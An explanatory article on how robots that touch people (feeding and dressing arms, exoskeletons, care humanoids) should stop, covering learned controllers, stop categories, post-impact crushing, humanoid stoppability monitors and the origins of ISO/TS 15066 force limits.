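# Stop conditions for learned controllers in robots that touch human bodies

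## What is a stop condition, and what changes when the controller is learned?

A stop condition is a rule that specifies when and how a robot must stop. All industrial machines have such rules, but they are harder to write for robots whose job is to touch people: massage robots, powered exoskeletons, arms that feed, dress or wash someone, and humanoids that lift patients out of bed. Engineers traditionally protected people from robots by keeping the two apart, as Farajtabar and Charbonneau recount in *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). When the task requires contact, engineers typically keep the robot's forces within a safe range. But a person can want or need the robot to stop long before it presses too hard.

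A growing number of these machines also use a learned controller, or policy, for part of their control. A policy is a control rule, usually a neural network, trained on data to turn sensor readings into motion or force commands. Nobody has written explicit rules for what it will do when the person moves.

Suppose a robot arm is feeding someone who cannot lift a fork. The person opens their mouth, and the arm starts moving the food forward. When the fork is a few centimetres from their lips, they turn to answer somebody across the table. For *FEAST*, a paper on a mealtime robot from Cornell University, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who need help with eating what they would want from such an arm. One replied that after a head turn, "the robot should not try to feed me at that position".

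In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) had tested the same situation a year earlier. They strapped 15 volunteers without disabilities into a wheelchair and had them turn from one person to another while the fork approached. An arm that located the mouth only once, at the start, often kept moving toward where the mouth had been, while an arm that tracked the mouth continuously followed the head. When the volunteers imitated a sudden forward spasm, the tracking arm drew back at once and resumed only when it was safe, but the other arm kept moving toward them.

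A stop condition has four parts, all of which appear in the spasm test. The trigger is the event or reading that causes the stop, here the jerk of the head. The response is what the robot then does. This arm retracts, but another might freeze or go slack. The third part is the state the robot must reach, such as standing still with the fork well clear of the face. The restart rule specifies what must be true, or who must agree, before the arm moves toward the mouth again.

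Leaving any of these vague can cause problems during feeding. An arm that freezes mid-bite leaves the fork between the person's teeth. If the arm stops when the person looks away, and the restart rule requires only that the trigger has cleared, the fork moves again the moment they glance back. FEAST uses two different restart rules. After startup, the arm stays still until the user does something. After an ordinary bite, the arm fetches the next one when a ten-second countdown ends unless the user chooses otherwise, so no response counts as permission.

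The turned head is a harder case than the spasm because the head's position alone doesn't show whether the person is refusing the food or still wants the bite while talking. The robot should follow the mouth to its new position only if the person still wants the bite.

### The vocabulary of stopping

Machine safety has established terms for most of this. An emergency stop is one that a person triggers to avert harm, typically with a button. A protective stop brings motion to an orderly end for safety, and the machine's own safety system usually triggers it. *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014), the safety standard for personal care robots, defines a safe state as a condition in which the robot presents no impending hazard. A motionless or unpowered robot is not necessarily safe. During the home trials of FEAST, the arm fell while switching controllers after a drink, and the researchers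 suspected a voltage drop.

Roboticists use these terms loosely. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes caregiving arms with an "emergency stop" that triggers when the measured force exceeds a preset limit. Because no person triggers it, it is a protective stop in the stricter vocabulary. The difference matters in practice because a person can press a button for reasons that the robot's sensors don't measure.

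A safety function is any machine function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as limiting force or stopping. Its performance level is a grade for how reliably it must work, from a, the least demanding, to e. A separate standard, ISO 13849-1, defines the levels, which correspond to rates of dangerous failure. Level d, for example, means fewer than one such failure per million hours of operation.

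A robot that holds a single fork can need several of these functions. On FEAST, both the user and an experimenter have an emergency stop button. A watchdog, which is a program that only checks that the sensors and buttons still work, sends the arm to its safety state if one of them fails. The system detects collisions from unexpected torque at the joints. The fork's holder also has a deliberate weak point that snaps under excessive force, without any software, so that only the tip stays in the mouth.

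### The layers between a camera and a motor

A robot of this kind has several layers of control. At the top, the policy takes images, forces and joint positions and outputs a target, such as where the hand should go next. The low-level controller below it is a fast, hand-designed loop that turns the target into motor torques. Safety functions can overrule both, and the motors carry out the resulting command. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou et al., 2026) sorts 53 recent learning methods that use touch or force in much the same way. A first policy generates the motion, a second may refine it from contact readings, and a controller with explicit force rules connects the result to the hardware.

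The layers run at very different speeds. The mouth tracker from *Feel the Bite* updates five to ten times a second. FEAST uses the same tracker, but its lower-level compliant controller (one that gives way when pushed) runs about a thousand times a second. A fork moving at 10 cm per second travels one or two centimetres between tracker updates, while the controller makes 100 to 200 corrections. Any response needed within milliseconds of contact must therefore come from the lower layers.

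Speed is one reason to split the work between a learned policy and a conventional controller. Another is that holding a position and holding a force conflict once the robot is in contact, as Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey that covers massage. For example, a command to move to a point inside a stiff surface produces a large force. Most of the learned methods they reviewed therefore output target positions, forces or stiffnesses, and leave the raw torques to a conventional controller.

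A policy can set a force without specifying it directly, through stiffness. A compliant controller makes the arm behave roughly like a spring between the hand and its target, so the steady force equals the stiffness times the distance between them. If the target lies 2 cm beyond the point where the fork has met a cheek, the fork presses with 4 newtons at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, about the weight of a 400-gram object, and with 40 newtons at 2,000 newtons per metre.

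### Where learning enters

Perception is the part of the controller most often learned. If it goes wrong, every rule that depends on it acts on false information. Even a correct rule for turned heads fails when the tracker has locked onto the caregiver standing behind the wheelchair. Jenamani and colleagues anticipated this error, so FEAST accepts a head position only inside a zone that matches the user's own range of motion. A position outside that zone sends the arm to its safety state.

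A controller can also learn the motion. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) trained a policy to pull a sleeve onto an arm by imitating demonstrations, and *Into My Arms* (2026) trained one entirely in simulation to carry a body from a bed to a wheelchair with the humanoid AIREC. If the learned part only proposes where to move, the layers under it can still cap speed and force.

That protection gets weaker when training also sets the stiffness or the force. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, describes a policy that passes a target position and a stiffness to a controller running at 500 cycles a second. The controller still does the yielding, but the policy decides how much. *CompliantBot* (2026) goes further and trains the yielding itself, using a simulated spring that pulls on randomly chosen parts of a humanoid's body. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on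 Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy chooses where and how hard to push to roll a patient over in bed. The programmers clamp its pushes at 200 newtons vertically and 300 horizontally. Whether or not those limits are well chosen, they hold whatever the network outputs. The humanoid in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) instead learned gentle contact from a reward for staying within a comfortable range of force, which makes hard pushes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

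The decision to stop can itself be learned. In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) recorded head movements and throat vibrations from 14 people during meals and trained a small network to predict the seconds until the next bite. If the prediction exceeds a threshold that the user can adjust, the arm stops; otherwise it moves on. With the best threshold for each person, these commands agreed about 70% of the time with the choices people had made by holding down a button. An arm that never stopped would have agreed 40% of the time. These figures understate how often the timing was acceptable, because people accept more than one timing. All 15 people who later tested the system found its timing appropriate when they ate alone.

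A learned stop can pace a meal quite well, but it would be a poor last defence. Nobody used it as one, and the trials in two people's homes kept FEAST's buttons and other safety features. In those trials, the arm also did not respond to the learned stop signal over the last 5 cm, because earlier testers had kept halting it by accident when they opened their mouths in anticipation. The person in the opening example turned away within those same few centimetres.

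### The devices

Training has reached different layers in different machines, and the people they touch are not equally able to call a halt.

| Device | What is typically learned | How it touches the body | Who can normally stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massage robots | Location of the body surface; sometimes the path and the pressure | Sustained pressing and sliding on muscle | The person on the table; an attendant |
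| Feeding arms | Tracking of the mouth; picking up food; when to approach or pause | A utensil near or inside the mouth | The person eating, with a button or interface they can operate; a caregiver |
| Dressing arms | The pulling motion; tracking of the limb under cloth | Through the garment, along an arm | The person, if they can reach or call out; a caregiver |
| Bathing arms | Recognition of the limb; sometimes the wiping motion | Wiping the skin; in some systems lifting the limb | The person, if they can reach or call out; a caregiver |
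| Exoskeletons | Recognition of the wearer's movement; timing and strength of assistance | Straps and cuffs that move with the limb | The wearer; a therapist in clinical use |
| Care humanoids | Whole-body motion, points of contact, sometimes force and yielding | Arms under or around the whole body | Mostly a supervisor; the person's own means vary |

An exoskeleton is the only device in the table that the person wears. ISO classes non-medical ones as "restraint type" robots, meaning they stay fastened to the body during use, whereas someone holding a powered walking aid can let go. Robot arms for dressing and bathing have a different weakness. *Dressing in Motion* reports that most earlier dressing research assumed the person's arm stays still, and *Manip4Care* (2025), which has a robot reposition the person's limbs, reports the same of earlier bathing systems. That assumption fails when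 the person pulls their arm away.

The person a care humanoid touches is usually not its operator. AIREC completed its transfer without human intervention, but it was moving a medical mannequin 155 cm tall and weighing 15 kg. The mannequin was much lighter than an adult of that height and, unlike a patient, could not object.

### Fixed and updated controllers

People call two kinds of controller "adaptive", and they raise different problems. Some controllers stay fixed after training but behave differently with each person because their inputs differ. The WAFFLE model, for example, uses the same network for everybody, but stops more often for somebody who talks a lot. Other controllers keep learning during use, so the same input may lead to a different action on Friday than it did on Monday. Gordon (2024) describes a feeding arm that keeps learning how to pick up unfamiliar foods and has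 an ordinary accessibility button as its emergency stop.

FEAST falls somewhere between a hand-written controller and a learned one. Users tell it in plain language what they want changed, and a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) translates the request into new settings for hand-written routines. This changes how the arm behaves without any network learning.

### What gets harder

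An inspector can read the rule in a hand-written controller. FEAST's speed setting, for example, has three values, and an inspector can check each one. In WAFFLE, only the last step is readable, where a number is compared with a threshold. The network's processing of a second of throat vibration is spread over its weights, and reading them doesn't reveal which movement it will miss. Inspectors have to test the network instead, and a test covers only the people and movements included in it.

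*Feel the Bite* shows how much that matters. Its robot arm classifies each contact between utensil and person as an accidental bump on the way into the mouth, a push of the tongue, a spasm or a bite, and reacts accordingly. Jenamani and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,072 contacts from six volunteers. It had an F1 score of 0.90 on new contacts from the same six people and 0.87 on a person who was not in its training data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In a later, less controlled study with 14 volunteers, the score was 0.72, though changes to the robot between the studies may account for part of the fall. None of these volunteers had a disability, while some of the people the arm is meant for have real spasms, stiff tongues or sensitive gag reflexes.

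Even so, the complete system fed 13 such people, and they rated it safe and comfortable. A likely reason is that the classifier only switches between two controllers, both of which give way when pushed, so a wrong label causes discomfort before it causes anything worse. A wrong label would be more dangerous if the same classifier controlled the only stop.

Learning is also not to blame for every error on an unfamiliar body. The arm that aimed at where the mouth had been failed because its system located the mouth only once, and better perception fixed the problem. A fork hides the mouth just when the mouth's position matters most. Under those conditions, the trained head model in *Feel the Bite* located points on the mouth to within about 4 mm, while methods from two earlier feeding systems were off by 83 and 110 mm. Without a model like this, there would be no usable trigger.

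Test results describe the controller as it was on the day of the test, so they may not hold after an update. When Jenamani and colleagues retrained their contact classifier with about ten examples of each contact type from each new person, the average score rose from 0.72 to 0.77. But an average can rise even if the classifier no longer detects a particular spasm that it used to detect. Side effects were easier to see in FEAST, where one user asked for a button to mark the end of a sip, which is the signal for the arm to withdraw, and the language model also changed the signal for forks and wipes.

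FEAST addressed this by restricting what an update can change. The language model can add only three kinds of step to a routine (a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retraction) and can set values only within ranges the researchers chose beforehand. When an occupational therapist asked for the face wipe to come within 3 cm, the check rejected the change. The researchers could still change the limits themselves, and during one meal they lowered the fork's limit from 7 cm to 6 cm because the user needed it closer.

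## What should a robot do once it has been told to stop?

Once a stop triggers, a robot can lose power at once, brake and then lose power, or brake and stay powered. *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016), the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, labels these stop categories 0, 1 and 2. The numbers describe what happens to the power supply and don't rank the stops by safety.

A category 0 stop is uncontrolled because the motors lose power while the machine is still moving, leaving brakes and friction to bring it to rest. On a Universal Robots arm, every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related controls develop a fault. In a category 1 stop, the arm slows along its programmed path and loses power once it is still.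 A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors stay powered afterwards. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells operators to keep people out of the area while an axis coasts to rest, but this precaution can't protect someone already lying under the arm.

A manual from the motor maker JVL quotes the requirement that an emergency stop be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, and override all other functions. Both categories end with the power off. That suits a press or a conveyor, but a robot bearing a person's weight needs a category 1 stop whose controlled phase lasts long enough to lower the person onto a mattress before the power goes off.

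The categories also don't specify how hard the robot keeps pressing after it stops. Many robot arms have brakes that close when they lose power, so a category 0 stop, which cuts the power, locks them against whatever they are touching. A machine without such brakes goes slack, which can leave someone standing in a powered exoskeleton without support.

### Crushing after the first impact

When a robot arm hits someone, the first impact is over before the controller can do much about it. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, explains that the force of this impact depends mainly on the arm's speed and effective mass. The controller's response matters in the slower phase that follows, when the arm may keep pressing. The paper states that most real-world injuries, and especially deaths, come from this second phase.

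They cite only two news stories for that claim, but US death records are consistent with it. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. Running machinery caught or compressed the worker in 25 of them, and an object or piece of equipment struck the worker in five. Most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, so the proportions may differ for care robots, which are usually slower and lighter. For severe injuries more generally, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* recommends that a robot's response after contact should aim to limit finger amputations, which a bump alone rarely causes.

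A robot that freezes when told to stop can keep pressing on a person it has pinned. In an early case, in Michigan in 1984, a die-casting robot pinned a worker between its back end and a steel safety pole. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) records that the robot stalled and kept up the pressure on his chest until his heart and breathing stopped. He died five days later. The medical examiner found no physical signs of crush injury, and X-rays of his bones and organs were clear. Nobody had commanded the robot to freeze, but a robot that froze on command would have pressed on him in the same way.

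Vorndamme's research group measured the difference between freezing and yielding. For *IROS 2022 Experiment Description*, the group drove a robot arm into a force sensor that imitated a forehead, a calf or an abdomen, and compared nine responses over ten trials each. At 0.25 metres per second, the peak force hardly depended on the response, ranging from 139 to 150 newtons on the forehead and from 118 to 121 on the calf.

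Half a second later, an arm that only stopped was still pressing with about 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object, on all three imitation body parts. With every other response, about 1 newton or less remained. A test that recorded only the peak force would have missed this difference. Compressing the spring that stood in for the calf takes 60 newtons per millimetre, so stopping less than a millimetre too deep was enough to leave that much force. When the arm approached at 0.04 metres per second, the same stop left between 1 and 6 newtons, so a slower approach also reduces the force that remains after the impact.

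### Yielding and backing away

The alternatives to freezing have their own hazards. The simplest alternative is for the motors to support only the arm's own weight, so that a light push moves it. Roboticists call this zero-gravity control. The arm can also retreat, for instance by moving 9 cm in the direction the contact pushed it.

In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme and colleagues tested ten collision responses on an arm that hits a hand resting on a table. Some compliant responses made the arm move away faster than the speed limit they had set. In tests with an obstacle behind the arm, one retreat caused a second collision, though its force stayed within limits. Stopping and zero-gravity control performed best overall for this task, although a stop can clamp the hand. The researchers therefore recommend that the arm stop if the struck body part can move away freely and go limp if it can't.

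Choosing how to stop is more complicated when the robot is holding something. When the arm held an open container, one of the limp modes let it tip too far. A hybrid mode that let the hand drift but not tilt kept the container upright. A feeding arm holding a cup of hot tea could use the same mode.

Two features of this work transfer badly to care. First, the arm treated any external force above 10 newtons as a collision, but a massage robot may press harder than that throughout a session. Vorndamme and colleagues acknowledge that separating task forces from collision forces is difficult when the robot relies on its internal sensors. Second, after a reflex, the robot waits for a recovery signal, which may be a touch, a command or a timeout, then retraces its path to the place of the collision and carries on from there. A factory worker has probably moved their hand by then, but a person in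 bed may still be lying in that place, and a timeout would bring the arm back without their agreement.

Learning could be used here with less risk than elsewhere. The group considers learned reflexes incompatible with present safety standards because nobody can guarantee what they will do. But if engineers first test each reflex and discard the unsafe ones, a learned component could choose among the rest. A bad choice would then cause discomfort or delay more often than danger, provided that the robot has classified the situation correctly.

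### When the robot bears the person's weight

Zero-gravity control works for a trapped hand because the arm is carrying only its own weight. A 70 kg patient adds almost 700 newtons, and a robot holding the patient will drop them if it switches to zero-gravity control without including that weight in the controller's model.

Lifting and rolling therefore need another option, a hold. Unlike a freeze, which fixes the robot's position whatever the force, a hold maintains the supporting force and lets the position give a little, for example when the patient breathes or shifts. The table shows how each response would work in three situations. Its entries follow from the mechanics, and the experiments above correspond only to the clamped limb.

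| Response | Limb clamped against a bed | Patient half rolled over | Patient being lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The pressure continues | The patient stays on their side against rigid arms | The weight stays supported, but the patient is stuck in the air |
| Go limp | The person can push the arm off, if strong enough | The patient rolls back, or on over the edge | The patient falls |
| Hold | The pressure continues at the chosen level | Suits a short pause | Suits a short pause |
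| Back away | The limb comes free, if the way is clear | The patient loses support, unless the arms lower them | The patient falls |
| Finish the movement | The crushing may get worse | May be safest past the tipping point, unless the movement itself hurts | Works if a bed or chair is close |

The best stop response when a robot is clamping someone's limb is about the worst when it is holding a patient in the air. A robot that could face both situations therefore needs more than one stop response. To choose between them, it needs information about whether it is carrying someone, and that information must be at least as reliable as the stop itself.

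A robot lifting a patient should hold, lower the person to the nearest surface, let go, and only then cut the power. The right response also depends on the reason for the stop, which a single stop signal doesn't convey. If a motor is overheating, it is reasonable to finish the last few centimetres of a transfer. But if the patient has cried out because their shoulder is twisting, continuing in the same direction may injure them, so the robot should reverse.

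### Learning to roll a patient

Training a policy to roll someone over doesn't automatically teach it how to stop halfway. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning*, from the University of California, San Diego, is a good example because its designers took the patient's safety seriously. The task is a log roll, in which the shoulders and hips turn together to protect the spine. The simulated person can move in 21 ways, three of them in the spine, and varies in height from 1.4 to 2 metres.

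The simulation has no robot, so the policy picks two of four body regions and applies forces to them directly. It can change its grip once, after 40% of the roll, much as a person swaps hands to slow the descent. It learned by trial and error in 4,096 parallel simulations, with penalties for twisting the spine, rolling too fast, lifting the body off the ground and using more force.

The researchers then tested the policy 100 times on each of five simulated bodies scaled to real people. It completed 85.3% of the rolls, and 70.2% of all rolls were both complete and within the safety limits, which allow the spine to twist by no more than 10 degrees. About one roll in seven put the patient on their back but broke a limit on the way. In those rolls, the twist peaked at 11.7 degrees, slightly over the limit.

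Capping the force at 200 newtons vertically and 300 horizontally can't guarantee a safe roll, because a similar amount of force can roll a patient well or badly depending on when and where the robot applies it. The researchers also tried constant pushes, set at the strong end of the forces the policy used in its own successful rolls. These pushes finished 80% of the rolls, but none safely, and they twisted the spine by up to 27 degrees.

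Information about an injury also didn't help much. When the policy's input included which joint was injured, it reduced that joint's movement by at most 7% on an intact body. The 31% reduction reported in the abstract came from bodies with part of a limb missing. A patient with a painful hip but intact limbs would therefore have to rely on the robot stopping.

But the training doesn't teach the policy how to stop safely. A simulated run ends when the roll succeeds, time runs out or the body breaks a safety limit. After a broken limit, the simulator applies a penalty and starts again. In a real bed, the patient would still be on their side, and the policy would have no experience of bringing them down from there. The simulated person is also passive and never resists or grabs the bed rail.

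Experiments on hardware have mostly avoided the problem in other ways. Some earlier systems required patients to turn onto their side or bend a knee themselves, and others were tested on unrealistic dummies. A robot that can hold a 15 kg mannequin like AIREC's in mid-air during a pause may not be able to hold an adult four times as heavy.

### Why a humanoid can't simply lose power

A walking humanoid can't stay upright without power, unlike a robot arm bolted to a table. Its feet can't pull on the floor, so it stays up only by continually adjusting its joints. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for an IEEE study group, give an average weight of 66 kg for current humanoids. They warn that after a catastrophic failure such a machine is likely to tumble or slump and trap whatever is underneath. They also say that helping an elderly person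 out of bed is beyond the present standard for collaborative robots.

A humanoid therefore needs a fallback controller, a separate program that brings it to a stable pose when somebody presses the button. Whether the fallback succeeds depends on what the robot was doing at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built a system called PRISM to predict this. It estimates the probability that a stop would succeed from the robot's present state *x*:

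$$V(x)=\Pr\big(\exists\, T\le T_{\max}:\; x_T\in \text{Stable},\;\; x_t\in \text{Safe for all } t\le T \;\big|\; x_0=x\big)$$

The fallback must bring the robot to the stable pose, a set upright stance with both feet on the ground, within a fixed time and without falling, exceeding a joint limit or hitting something it shouldn't. A state *x* counts as stoppable if *V(x)*, the probability that the fallback succeeds from *x*, is at least a threshold, α. With α at 0.95, a stop from a state exactly at the threshold would fail one time in twenty.

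The monitor can trigger the fallback itself as soon as its estimate drops below α. The threshold must be high enough that the stop still usually works when the alarm goes off, because stopping is already getting harder by then. If the true probability drops sharply between two readings, for example because the robot trips, the alarm comes too late.

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a machine with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded the robot's states as it did its job, loaded those states into a simulator and ran the fallback from each one. They labelled a state 1 if the stop succeeded and 0 if it failed. Each run gives only a yes or no, but a network trained on many similar states learns the share that succeeds. Most states are easy to judge, so they repeatedly looked for the states where the network's error was largest and sampled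 more densely around them. They began with three recordings of the task and added three per round. After 17 rounds and 7,339 labelled states, the network recognised 87.9% of the unstoppable states in simulation. A network trained on about the same amount of evenly sampled data recognised 78.3%.

The robot, a Unitree G1, had to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it across the room and put it down. On five new recordings from the physical robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of unstoppable states but only 70.0% of stoppable ones, so it would have raised a false alarm in the other 30%. The labels came from simulated stops, so these figures don't show how often the real robot would have stayed upright. In simulation, when friction between the feet and the floor was higher than expected, the share of unstoppable states the monitor caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the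 robot tripped in ways that were absent from training.

In evenly sampled simulation data, the fallback failed from about 28% of states. Typically the robot's feet were still and its arms hit something on the way to the stable pose, because the fallback had no information about the surroundings. The robot seldom lost its balance while walking. The danger was concentrated in picking up and putting down. This is the most important detail for a care humanoid, because it would have its arms around somebody at those moments.

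### Choosing the threshold

Sun and colleagues report how the monitor performed at six thresholds in simulation. In these tests a lower threshold is more cautious, the reverse of the formula, apparently because the network's output measures danger instead of safety. Suppose the robot passes through 1,000 states, of which 300 are unstoppable, close to the share in their data. Their accuracy figures then give these counts:

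| Threshold | Unstoppable states missed, of 300 | Needless alarms, of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 2 | 266 |
| 0.49 | 5 | 150 |
| 0.51 | 11 | 82 |
| 0.53 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.55 | 33 | 22 |
| 0.57 | 55 | 8 |

Neighbouring states resemble one another, so 266 alarms would mean fewer than 266 separate stops. The best value still depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless alarm, 0.51 gives the lowest weighted total of errors. If it is fifty times as bad, 0.47 does.

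For a robot carrying a box, a high ratio makes sense because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. When the robot is holding a patient, a needless stop could cause a fall if the fallback moves the arms to their standard pose. If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold in the table is 0.55, which misses 33 unstoppable states. Tuning the threshold can't solve this, so the stop has to be made harmless to the patient before it makes sense to trigger it readily.

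A robot could also use the estimate to delay a stop. If the fallback would fail now but succeed a second later, the robot could finish lowering its arms first. This is sensible when the monitor itself proposes the stop, but harder to reconcile with an emergency button, which must override everything else. A humanoid that ends up balancing on its feet also still needs power, so the fallback amounts to a category 2 stop, which IEC 60204-1 doesn't accept for an emergency stop. To meet the rule, the robot would have to sit, kneel or lean on something before the power goes off.

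Sun and colleagues also argue that recognising over 99% of unstoppable states satisfies Safety Integrity Level 2, an industrial grade of reliability. That goes too far, because for a function in continuous use these grades refer to dangerous failures per hour. Converting a percentage of correctly sorted simulator states into that rate requires knowing how often the robot enters unstoppable states and how often the hardware fails.

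### If stopping upright won't work

PRISM does not specify what a robot should do when no safe stop remains. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) addresses this case with Safe-Stop, a method that trains the stopping behaviour itself and checks each stop command against two estimates. The first is based on the outcomes of earlier stops by the same policy, as in PRISM. The second uses a method from control theory to estimate from the robot's physical state whether it can still recover. If both indicate that stopping is feasible, the robot stops. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist fast movement so that the robot sinks instead of crashing down.

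Safe-Stop's stopping policy and estimators don't depend on what the robot was doing before, so they transfer to new tasks without retraining. This is a practical advantage over PRISM, whose monitor learns the states of one task in one place. Requiring two estimates to agree also protects against an error in one of them, though less so if both fail in the same unfamiliar situation.

PRISM's experiments included no person in contact with the robot, and the abstract of Safe-Stop mentions none. A controlled collapse is a reasonable last resort in an empty room, but a patient in the robot's arms would fall too. Research on falling also tends to overlook people in contact with the robot. *SafeFall* (2025), for example, uses models of damage to the robot to train full-size humanoids to fall well. A posture that protects the robot's head and joints could still put the robot's weight on the person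 below.

The formula for *V* could cover a patient if the state included the patient's position and the forces on their body, and if "safe" ruled out dropping or crushing them. The stable pose would become a stable pair of poses, with the robot standing clear and the patient lying on a bed or sitting in a chair. The labels would be harder to get, because each one requires simulating how a frightened person moves when the robot carrying them suddenly changes course.

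## How much force is too much, and where do the limits come from?

A robot that stops when it presses too hard needs a defined limit. Many designers take theirs from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It lists the maximum force and pressure a robot may apply to each region of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot systems, adopted these limits unchanged, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. ISO wrote the limits for factory workers whom a robot bumps or traps by accident, so anyone applying them to a care robot needs to know what they measure.

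### What a limit can restrict

Force is the total push on the body, and pressure is that push divided by the area of contact. A force of 50 newtons through a pad of 50 square centimetres produces a pressure of 1 newton per square centimetre. The same force through the end of a spoon handle, with half a square centimetre of contact, produces 100 newtons per square centimetre.

A designer can also limit the energy a moving arm has available to deform tissue on impact, or limit its speed, which is easier for a controller to cap. Neither replaces a pressure limit. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain and the ball causes little or none. Duration also matters, because pressure that feels like nothing for a minute can cut off blood flow to the skin over several hours and start a pressure ulcer.

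The place on the body matters as much as any of these. A palm has thick skin and padding over bone. In the throat, the airway and the arteries to the brain lie just under the surface, so a push barely felt on the palm can stop someone breathing. The neck sites in the ISO table are a neck muscle and the seventh cervical vertebra, the bump at the base of the neck, not the throat. The table's limits, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023), are 150 newtons for the neck and 140 for hands and fingers, so a quick reader might wrongly conclude that the throat can withstand more force than the hand.

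### The pain tests

The limits are based on when pain begins, on the assumption that a contact too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure. The main experiment took place at the University of Mainz and ended in 2014. Researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 at 29 places on the body, according to *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary by DGUV, the German accident insurers who paid for the experiment. A machine pressed a small probe into each place with steadily rising force until the person felt pain.

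The median pain threshold at the chewing muscle was 15 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth of people felt pain at 9 newtons or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. The median at the pad of the index finger was 58 newtons.

Any single limit has to fall somewhere in that spread of pain thresholds. ISO set its pressure limits for clamping at the 75th percentile, so about three people in four would already have started to feel pain at the limit.

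The force limits have a weaker basis than the pressure limits. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe most of the values in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional, because nobody had a complete, verified set when ISO published it. Their institute, Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg, ran three studies to produce one and collected about 29,000 results. For clamping, the researchers used the same type of machine as Mainz. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum at each volunteer, a little faster each time, until the person said "stop". The contact pieces were a metal block 14 mm wide with rounded edges and a soft foam pad 30 mm across.

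When the foam pad was pressed slowly against the chewing muscle, volunteers began to feel pain at 32 newtons on average. ISO's limit for the face is 65 newtons. On the abdomen, pain began at 43 newtons on average, and the limit is 110. Some of these "pain limits" are therefore at least twice the average force at which pain began, and the 2025 standard still kept them.

The physicians involved refused to allow any tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close by. They feared that a volunteer might lose consciousness and fall.

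The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before the contact. In the clamping tests, each of them also held a switch they could use to make the probe spring back the moment it hurt. The published numbers therefore come from people who could end the pressing instantly. A robot that obeys the force limit but has no such switch lacks a protection the volunteers had.

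### From a force to a speed

The controller reacts too late to soften the first impact, so the robot can stay within a force limit only if it is moving slowly enough when it makes contact. ISO/TS 15066 converts force limits into speed limits by modeling the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them that represents the tissue.

The robot's effective mass, *m*<sub>R</sub>, is the mass the person would feel behind the blow. ISO approximates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the robot carries. The body part has an effective mass too, *m*<sub>H</sub>, and the tissue has a stiffness, *k*. At the moment of deepest compression both masses are moving at the same speed, and the energy lost from their motion is stored in the spring:

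$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}$$

Setting *F* to the force limit and solving for the speed gives

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Zanella and colleagues calculate the permitted speed for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kg by ISO's approximation. For the face, the force limit is 65 newtons, the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre and the effective mass is 4.4 kg. These values give a reduced mass μ of about 2.45 kg and a permitted speed of 0.15 metres per second.

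If the person's head is against a headrest, it can't recoil. The body then behaves like an infinitely heavy object, μ rises to the robot's full 5.545 kg, and the permitted speed falls to 0.10 metres per second. This is the more realistic case for someone eating in a wheelchair or lying in bed.

The table applies the same calculation to other regions. The forces, stiffnesses and masses come from ISO, and the speeds are calculated with the formula for this one arm. For a brief impact, ISO doubles the force limit everywhere except on the head and face, so the fifth column uses the doubled values where they apply.

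| Region | Force limit, clamped (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed if free to recoil (m/s) | Speed if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Neck | 150 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Stiffness explains much of the difference. The abdomen compresses by 11 mm before the force reaches its limit, and the face by less than 1 mm. The neck row shows the danger of using the formula mechanically, because the formula would let the arm strike the neck about nine times as fast as the face. A presentation by Fraunhofer IFF (2019) listed impacts to the head and neck as "currently not allowed".

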